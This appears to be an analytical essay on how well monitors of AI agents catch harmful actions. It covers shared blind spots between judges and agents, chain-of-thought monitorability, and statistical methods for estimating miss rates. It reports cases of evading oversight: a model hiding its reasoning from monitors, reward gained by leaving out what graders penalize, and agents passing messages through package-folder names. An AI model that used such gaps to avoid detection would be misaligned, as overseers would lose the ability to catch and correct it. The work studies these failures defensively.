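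| Source of the results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Many models choose the same wrong answer when it looks plausible, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly appear to share an error. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, so the figures don't measure how often two models fail on the same question.

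Choosing a judge from another company seems to help only a little. On Helm, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2.2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs. Accuracy had a larger effect, as an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added about 5.5 points. On HuggingFace, the same increase added only about 1.4 points, while sharing a company added 6.6 and sharing a basic design 7.6. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

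Kim and colleagues then had some of the models act as judges, with each judge's own answers replacing the answer key. Each judge overrated less accurate models, because it accepted any wrong answer that matched its own. In some cases the effect was much larger for models from the judge's own company. Each judge also underrated models more accurate than itself. In a gate, accepting a shared error would be a miss, and rejecting a correct answer would be a false block.

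Adding more judges may also help less than it would if their errors were independent. In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues had each employer use a randomly chosen model to select a quarter of the applicants for interview. If 20 employers chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews, but in the simulation about 20% got none. Some of that agreement is legitimate, since an applicant who can't do the job should be rejected everywhere.

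Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured whether models fail on the same questions. They started from an existing measure called error consistency. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so their results would match on 82%. If the results actually match on 91%, the measure is

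(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

In this example, the two models are wrong together on 5.5% of questions. When one fails, the other also fails 55% of the time, compared with 10% if their errors were unrelated. Goel and colleagues refined the measure by counting different wrong answers as disagreements and accounting for the probability each model gave each answer.

They then had nine models grade written answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher scores were deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble a good judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, even though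 the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

In a third experiment, Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Mistakes were more similar among the more accurate models. If that trend has continued, replacing a judge with a stronger one may reduce its errors but increase the share of them that the agent also makes.

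Both studies used exam questions and models that are now old, and neither tested whether a judge recognizes a harmful action. Goel and colleagues also caution that they found a correlation but did not establish its cause. Ji and colleagues' test of auto mode is more relevant, because Anthropic models both proposed the actions and judged them. Shared errors could help explain the classifier's 70% miss rate, but the classifier also lacked the lists of owners, so an unrelated model might have missed just as many actions.

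### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. A monitor that reads it may discover a plan before any single action looks suspicious.

The monitored model writes the reasoning that the judge uses as evidence, so a judge could understand every sentence and still miss a plan that the reasoning left out. A more accurate judge, or one from another company, would not help. An aircraft's monitor would have a similar problem if its only height reading came from the autopilot.

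OpenAI uses the term *monitorability* for how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. In its example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that doesn't mention it.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it writes there. The system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial". Forkast reports that a measure of the model's control over its reasoning rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. Astra sometimes avoided detection in tests where OpenAI instructed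 it to.

OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what its developers or users intended. But a fall in monitorability could also reduce the number of flags. Suppose Sol commits 100 serious violations and a monitor flags 80. If the monitor flags 40 for Astra, Astra may have committed 50 violations, with 80% flagged, or 100, with 40% flagged. We can't tell which from the number of flags alone, but OpenAI's other tests also found that Astra was less likely to break security and safety restrictions, which makes a real improvement more plausible.

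Researchers also worry that future designs will put less of a model's reasoning into words. Astra uses a "looped" design, which applies the same layers repeatedly, letting the model do more calculation between written words. Fortune (2026) reports that this alarmed several safety experts. Their main concern was that other companies might take the technique further, not that the loops necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

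OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, as in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because each level of capability brings new complexity.

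Littlewood and Rushby's bound uses the probability that a secondary protection system is imperfect. A power station's safety case could estimate that probability, and the estimate would remain valid while the design stayed the same. A safety case that relied on reading a model's reasoning would need to estimate how often the model causes harm without writing anything that reveals it. That rate could change with every new model, as it appears to have done between Sol and Astra.

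OpenAI's guidelines are meant to keep the evidence from getting worse. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that automated graders should not see the chain of thought, because a model could earn higher rewards by leaving out whatever the grader penalized. Developers should also store transcripts so that nobody can alter them afterwards. This would protect a saved record but could not correct one that was already misleading. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use.

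OpenAI has since proposed that the industry limit how capable models may become, and that permission to pass the first limit depend mainly on whether developers can still monitor their models. Its reason was that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that an outside team from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI assessing several claims, including that any reasoning behind an attempt at subversion would be detectable. Apollo plans to publish its conclusions, although OpenAI may redact confidential information.

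### Making the failures less alike

Developers can make a judge's failures less like the agent's without making the judge perfect. Littlewood and Rushby argue that using different programs can help even though they sometimes fail together. They cite experiments in which the average benefit was considerable, and the separately designed software in Airbus flight controls, which had apparently had no critical failures. They do object to multiplying the programs' failure rates to estimate how often they will fail together.

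Giving the monitor different information may help more than choosing a different model. Caper and auto mode's classifier used the same model, so Caper's advantage came from better evidence. Combining monitors that use different inputs can also help, as Cunningham and colleagues found with a probe and a text classifier.

Different training can also give two models different strengths. Goel and colleagues took 12 pairs of models and trained the larger model in each pair on the smaller one's answers to 15 language tasks. The larger models improved most on tasks where the two had originally made different mistakes. The smaller models had evidently learned things that the larger ones had not, and a designer wants a monitor to have the same kind of knowledge that the monitored model lacks.

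A narrower task may also help because it is easier. An agent asked to clean up a project has to plan, write commands and keep track of what the user said, while its judge may only have to decide whether the user named a particular branch. A model might answer that question correctly even if it would have deleted the wrong branch as the agent. Goel and colleagues accept that checking is often easier than producing an answer, but warn that similarity between the judge and the agent may still affect the judge, for example through a shared preference for a certain style.

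NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes an OpenAI monitoring system that uses several kinds of information. Probes first screen the model's internal activity. A language model then reviews the agent's reasoning and use of tools, and another agent investigates anything the reviewer flags. The investigator can read other transcripts and run code, so it may correct a mistake the reviewer made from a single conversation.

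However, these stages work in sequence. Like the second stage of auto mode's classifier, the investigator never examines a case that the stage before it passed, so it can't catch that stage's misses, even if it makes different mistakes. At Sizewell B, by contrast, either protection system can shut down the reactor by itself. OpenAI's reviewer can catch some of the probes' misses because it also receives a random 5% of what they pass.

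Human reviewers can share blind spots too. People wrote the programs that failed together in the experiments on separately developed software, and Goel and colleagues cite research showing that recruiters prefer candidates whose skills resemble their own. People can also fail on the same cases as a model. In Anthropic's comparison of hired testers with auto mode, the testers refused 14.6% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5.2% of the 116 that it missed. If the failures had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116 instead of six.

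## Estimating how much harm a monitor misses

In Anthropic's comparison of hired testers with auto mode, the total number of dangerous commands was known to be 1,053, because the research vendor had inserted them. Nobody has such a total for ordinary use. If a monitor correctly stops *C* harmful actions and lets *M* through, its miss rate is

*M* / (*C* + *M*).

Developers can work out *C* by reviewing the actions the monitor blocked. *M* is harder to work out because the harmful actions that got through are mixed with many more harmless ones. Some of the harmful actions may also be of a kind nobody has thought to look for.

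### Tests on known harms

A developer can avoid this problem by collecting harmful cases in advance and counting how many the monitor misses. Suppose it misses none of *n* cases. If its true miss rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%, which is about

3/*n*.

With 300 cases the bound is 1%. If the monitor misses a case or two, the developer needs a larger test to support the same claim:

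| Claimed miss rate | Cases needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | About 30 | About 50 | About 60 |
| Below 1% | About 300 | About 475 | About 630 |
| Below 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,750 | About 6,300 |

The last row is where ONR's best class of safety system begins.

When there are several misses, a range is more informative than an upper bound. Auto mode's classifier missed about nine of 52 real overeager actions. The Wilson interval, a standard method that works well for small samples, puts the classifier's true miss rate on such actions at about 9% to 30%.

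These calculations allow for bad luck in drawing the cases, but not for a test set that differs from the harms in real use. Suppose a monitor misses 2% of direct requests for something harmful and 40% of disguised ones:

| | Miss rate | Share of the test set | Share of harms in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 2% | 50% | 90% |
| Disguised requests | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| **Overall miss rate** | | **21%** | **5.8%** |

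The test overstates the miss rate in this case. If attackers learn that disguises work and stop making direct requests, the miss rate in use rises to 40% and the test understates it. The conformal certificate that Ray proposed for e-mail judges also depends on the examples matching later violations.

Red-team results are even harder to convert into a rate, because a red team keeps searching until it finds failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that such a search may find failures too rare to occur in practice, and may miss common ones because the searchers tried the wrong kind of attack.

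Synthetic cases also tend to resemble one another. If a language model writes 300 attacks by rewording ten ideas, a monitor that recognizes all ten will probably catch all 300. The developer then has evidence about only ten kinds of attack, and the 1% bound is much too optimistic.

Developers use synthetic cases because finding natural ones takes a lot of review. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, somebody has to review about 300,000 actions to find 300 harmful ones.

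### Sampling what the monitor passed

To estimate the miss rate in real use, a developer can have people review a random sample of the actions that the monitor allowed. Suppose a monitor blocks 800 harmful actions in a month and passes 1,000,000 actions. Reviewers read 10,000 of the passed actions and find that two were harmful. They have read one passed action in 100, so the estimated number of misses is 2 × 100 = 200. The estimated miss rate is

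200 / (800 + 200) = 20%.

The reviewers found only two harmful actions, and another sample might easily have contained none or five. The 95% range for the number of missed harms is about 24 to 722, so the miss rate could be anywhere from 3% to 47%. If the reviewers had read 100,000 actions and found 20 harmful ones, the estimate would still be 20%, but the range would be 13% to 28%. If they had read 10,000 and found none, there could still be up to 300 missed harms, a miss rate of 27%.

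Lawyers use the same method when software searches a company's files for documents relevant to a lawsuit. In an *elusion test*, they read a random sample of the documents the software discarded to estimate the elusion rate, which is the share of discarded documents that are relevant. In the example above, the equivalent rate is 2 in 10,000, or 0.02%, while the miss rate is 20%. The elusion rate looks far better mainly because harm is rare.

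Social media platforms also sample what their moderation has let through. Meta estimates "prevalence", the share of content views that went to posts violating a particular policy, by having reviewers label a sample of views. Counting views rather than posts gives more weight to posts that more people saw. The developer of an agent might similarly give more weight to a deleted database than to a rude e-mail, since both count equally in a plain miss rate.

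Reviewers can find more misses for the same effort if they concentrate on actions that nearly triggered the monitor. If *N*ₕ is the number of passed actions in group *h*, and reviewers find *x*ₕ harmful ones among the *n*ₕ they read, the estimated number of misses is

Σ *N*ₕ*x*ₕ/*n*ₕ.

Suppose a judge gave 20,000 of the million passed actions a score just below the blocking threshold. Reviewers read 5,000 of these and find 40 harmful ones, which implies 160 in that group. They also read 5,000 of the other 980,000 and find none. The total estimate is 160, but the second group could still contain up to about 590 harmful actions. The judge would have scored these as safe, so a developer who reviewed only the borderline cases would never find them. OpenAI sends its reviewer a random 5% of what its probes pass, which could help to find such cases.

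Random sampling also covers only recorded actions. For example, a sample of the usual records would not have revealed that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were off for contractors.

### Mistakes by the reviewers

The 20% estimate assumes that the reviewers are always right. If they wrongly labeled one harmless action in 1,000 as harmful, they would report about ten false harms in a sample of 10,000, along with the two real ones. Twelve reported harms would imply 1,200 misses and a miss rate of 60%.

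Rechecking the 12 reported cases more carefully would correct this error, but it would not reveal harms that the reviewers overlooked. If the reviewers recognize only half of the harmful actions they read, the sample probably contained four of them, and the true miss rate is about 33%.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, use a correction for a similar problem with automated labels. It needs two measurements. *Precision* is the share of reported harms that are real, and *recall* is the share of real harms that are reported. Then

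real harms = reported harms × precision / recall.

For the reviewers, this gives 12 × (1/6) / (1/2) = 4 harms in the sample.

Precision is easy to measure because somebody can recheck the reported cases. To measure recall, a developer can secretly add examples of known harms to the cases reviewers check and count how many they report. But the developer can only add harms it already knows how to recognize, and reviewers may do worse on others.

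Reviewers of semantic harms may also lack necessary facts, such as what a patient asked a colleague to keep secret. Asking the people affected would sometimes settle the matter. The user who wanted help with a trip to Lisbon knows whether she meant the agent to buy a ticket, but she may be more willing to call the purchase a mistake if the trip is later cancelled. Clearing houses avoid this difficulty by back-testing their margins against market prices.

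### Harms of an unseen type

A developer who keeps a record of past harms can estimate how often new types will appear. The method comes from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who worked together on breaking German codes in the Second World War. Suppose a company has recorded 200 harms and sorted them by type, and 14 of them are the only one of their type. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the probability that the next harm will be of a new type is

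14/200 = 7%.

To see why, suppose we remove one of the 200 harms at random. Its type is missing from the other 199 only if it was one of the 14, which has a probability of 7%. If the next harm comes from the same source as the first 200, its type should be new about 7% of the time.

The result depends on how finely the company divides harms into types. If it counts "deleted something without permission" as one type, few harms will be the only one of their type, but more will be if it counts deleted branches, computing jobs and stored files separately. An estimate of 7% is therefore meaningful only together with the list of types.

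An estimate based on past incidents is also reliable only if the future resembles the past. When a company gives its agent a new tool, the agent can cause harms that were previously impossible, and the old record gives no information about how often it will. For example, OpenAI's agents used the names of folders in a package store to send messages to each other, and an estimate based on incidents from before they had access to the store could not have accounted for this.

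Finally, the company can record a harm only if somebody notices it. The 7% estimate covers only the harms that the company would record, so it leaves out any type that nobody can recognize, however common.

### Harms that two monitors miss

A developer with two monitors can use the overlap between the harms they catch to estimate how many both missed. Biologists count fish in a similar way, using a method called *capture–recapture*. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second group. If half of the second group have marks, the first catch probably included about half of the fish in the lake.

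Suppose monitor A catches 60 harms, monitor B catches 50, and 30 of these are the same. B caught 30 of the 60 that A caught, so it seems to catch about half of all harms. If its 50 catches are half of the total, the total is

60 × 50 / 30 = 100.

Together the monitors caught 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different harms, so about 20 got past both.

This calculation assumes that B is as likely to catch a harm that A missed as one that A caught. If the same harms are hard for both monitors, as is common with separately written programs, the estimate will be too low. Suppose, as an extreme case, there are another 100 harms that neither monitor can detect. The monitors still catch 60 and 50 with 30 in common, so the estimate is still 100, but the true total is 200.

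Anthropic's comparison of testers with auto mode can be used to check this method because the true total was known. Auto mode stopped 937 dangerous commands and the testers stopped 143, with 137 in common. Capture–recapture estimates a total of 978, which implies that neither stopped about 35, but the actual number was 110. The estimate was less than a third of the true figure, even though a person and a language model might seem different enough for the method to work.

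The estimate should improve if the two monitors rely on different evidence. For example, one might read commands while the other compares the files before and after, or user complaints could serve as the second monitor. Even then, it is safer to treat the result as a minimum than as a total.

### Estimating very rare outputs

Random sampling becomes impractical when harm is very rare. If one in a million actions the monitor passes is harmful, reviewers have to read about three million of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Researchers have therefore adapted methods from engineering and physics to estimate how often language models produce rare outputs. These methods mostly measure the model rather than a monitor, but a developer could apply them to a monitored model by counting only harmful outputs that the monitor lets through.

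A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse the same question many times and then give a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open models 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak. They first collected one answer to each request, with the model always choosing the most likely next token, and then 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each.

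| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and with so many answers even a very accurate judge can distort the result. If it mislabelled one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, about 63% of requests would appear to have at least one harmful answer even if none did. The judge must have made such errors less often on Olmo's answers, since only 17.9% of the requests had any answer it called harmful. The table does not show how many of the rare answers judged harmful actually were.

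#### Importance sampling

Collecting 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues reduced the number of answers needed with *importance sampling*, which samples from a second model that produces harmful answers more often and then corrects for the difference between the two models.

Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the second model gives it once in ten. Each time the second model gives this answer, the researchers count it as

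0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001

of a harmful answer. In 500 attempts they would expect about 50 such answers, which add up to 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's rate. With 500 attempts on the original model, they would probably have found no harmful answers at all.

In general, if *p*(*x*) is the probability that the original model gives answer *x*, *q*(*x*) is the same probability for the second model, and *h*(*x*) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *k* answers is

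(1/*k*) Σ *h*(*x*ᵢ) *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ).

The researchers made the second model by shifting the original's internal activations in a direction associated with unsafe behaviour. A large shift produces more harmful answers, but they may be unlike those the original would give, which makes the estimate erratic. The researchers therefore also mixed in the original model's predictions or let the original finish answers that the altered model had started. They tried combinations of these settings on a tenth of the requests and chose the one that worked best.

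The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison is less reliable for the rarest answers. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, 10,000 ordinary samples contain only about ten harmful answers, so the estimate from those samples may itself be wrong by nearly a factor of two.

The method also requires the model's weights, which outsiders do not have for most commercial models. If the altered model rarely produces some kind of harm that the original can produce, a limited sample may miss that kind of harm entirely.

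The probability of a harmful answer depended heavily on the exact wording of the request. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safety training. For Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with one of the rewordings. A developer who tests only one wording therefore learns little about how the model will answer people who ask the same question differently.

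#### Forecasting from a small test

Jones and colleagues used the variation between requests to forecast what would happen in a larger deployment. For each request in a small test, they measured the probability that the model would produce a harmful output. They used the highest of these probabilities to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of requests.

They found that if *p* is the highest probability among *n* requests, −ln *p* tends to shrink by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose the factor is one half:

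| Number of requests | −ln *p* | Highest probability of a harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

A developer who had tested only 1,000 requests could fit the pattern to the first two rows and predict the others. The researchers fitted it to the ten highest probabilities in their test, so one unusual request could noticeably change the forecast.

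The tests used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the method used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the ten with the highest probabilities.

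In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one particular sentence, or of a keyword in it, instead of judging whether an answer was harmful, because they could calculate that probability without generating thousands of answers. A model could give the same information in other words, and an answer containing the keyword might be useless. In a smaller experiment, they generated the answers and searched them for the keyword. The forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any request would have more than a 50% chance of producing the keyword. Angell and colleagues present importance sampling as a way to replace these measures with estimates based on a judge.

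The forecasts also assume that later requests come from the same source as the test requests. The researchers point out that attackers may change their requests in response to the model and people may start using it for new purposes. Their comparisons covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, whereas a popular model answers billions.

#### Working towards a rare event in steps

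SCARCE, the system that Wang and colleagues developed, uses *subset simulation*, a method that engineers have applied to structural failures for over two decades. The method divides a very rare event into a series of less rare ones. A probability of one in 100,000, for example, is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1.

The system draws samples and keeps the tenth that come closest to failure. It then generates more samples like those and repeats the selection until it reaches actual failures. With 20,000 samples at each of the five steps, it needs 100,000 in total. Ordinary sampling would need about ten million to reduce the typical error to 10%.

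An engineer can measure how close a bridge is to failure by the load on a beam. Jailbreaks have no such quantity, so SCARCE measures closeness to a jailbreak from the internal activations of a judge, Llama Guard 3. SCARCE counts an answer as a jailbreak if the judge gives it more than an 80% probability of being unsafe.

To estimate how often jailbreaks would occur among all users, they assumed that a fraction *η* of users are attackers and that everybody else causes almost no harm. The overall rate is then

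*η* × (the attackers' success rate).

If one user in 1,000 is an attacker and 5% to 25% of attacks succeed, the overall jailbreak rate is between 0.005% and 0.025%. If there are actually ten times as many attackers, the true rate is ten times as high. SCARCE cannot detect this error because the user has to supply *η*.

SCARCE's estimates differed from the reference figures by 2.6% on average. But those figures came from a limited number of attacks and were themselves uncertain by about 28% in either direction, so the true error could be larger than 2.6%. When the researchers switched to a different style of attack, the error rose to about 42%. It fell to 2.9% after they measured precision and recall again on examples of the new style. A developer would need labelled examples of a new attack to get a reliable estimate, and might not have them when the attack first appeared.

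#### Rare events that need no judge

Two other studies avoided using a judge by choosing events that a program can recognize exactly. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read, as measured by a readability formula.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimated how often a random input makes a particular token the model's most likely next token, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Like SCARCE, its method approaches the event in steps, but it searches the model's internal activations rather than actual texts. Methods that searched for texts often found none that produced the rarest tokens, so they estimated the probability as zero.

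An estimate of zero is especially dangerous if somebody uses it to decide whether a system is safe. Parulekar and Liu therefore compared methods using a score that can penalize underestimates more than overestimates. Their method usually did best when both errors counted about equally, but an older method did better when underestimates counted for much more, because it tended to overestimate. A developer worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the older method.

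Their results come from models with one, two or four layers, far smaller than those in commercial use. Even with over four billion random inputs, the rarest tokens appeared only about four times in the reference data, so the "true" values were uncertain by nearly half. Some activations the method finds may not correspond to any possible text. The researchers say their estimates can help diagnose a model but do not certify that it is safe.

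Neither study measured a harm. To estimate how often a model reveals something it was told in confidence, a developer would have to replace the readability formula or the chosen token with a judge. The sampling methods could then precisely estimate how often the judge flags an output, but the developer would still have to find out how often the judge is right.

### How little testing alone can show

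Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined what a long test without failures shows about a system that must almost never fail. They considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. For such an observer, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

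*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. Approximately the same reasoning applies to harmful cases. If a judge has caught 300 in a row, there is about an even chance that it will miss at least one of the next 300. An attacker with an automated tool might try that many in an afternoon.

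Regulators have required some aircraft systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. An observer would have to see a system run for a billion hours without failing, about 114,000 years, to have even odds that it will run for another billion. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, even at the required failure rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

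Littlewood and Strigini show that if the target is a typical time to failure of a million hours and the test lasts only a thousand, an observer must already believe from other evidence that the system meets the target. For a small monitor, a proof might justify that belief, although they warn that a proof may contain errors and applies to a description of the system, which may not match the real world. Nobody has a comparable reason to believe in advance that a language model will almost never miss a harm.

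Fixing failures as they appear also becomes less effective over time, because the faults that cause frequent failures are usually found first. In one command and control system, testing for about 12 times as long increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

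Correcting a fault can also introduce a new one, and the only way they saw to gain confidence that it had not was to run the program for a long time afterwards. Developers of a judge have the same problem when they reword its instructions or move it to a newer model. The change makes it a different judge from the one they tested, and no measure exists for how similar two pieces of software must be before evidence about one applies to the other.

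*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), explaining that they had never claimed a fixed limit for every system. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible since 1993. But as tests get longer, other doubts matter more, including whether we can trust the *test oracle*, the means of deciding if each result is correct.

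For semantic harms, the oracle that labels test cases is usually a person or another judge. Suppose a developer has a language model write three million test cases and a judge select the harmful ones, but 1% of those selected are actually harmless. A perfect monitor would let these through, so its measured miss rate would be 1%. If the judge also rejects every harmful case of a certain kind, the test will contain none of them, and a monitor that misses all such cases will have no higher a measured miss rate. Adding another three million cases would not correct either result.
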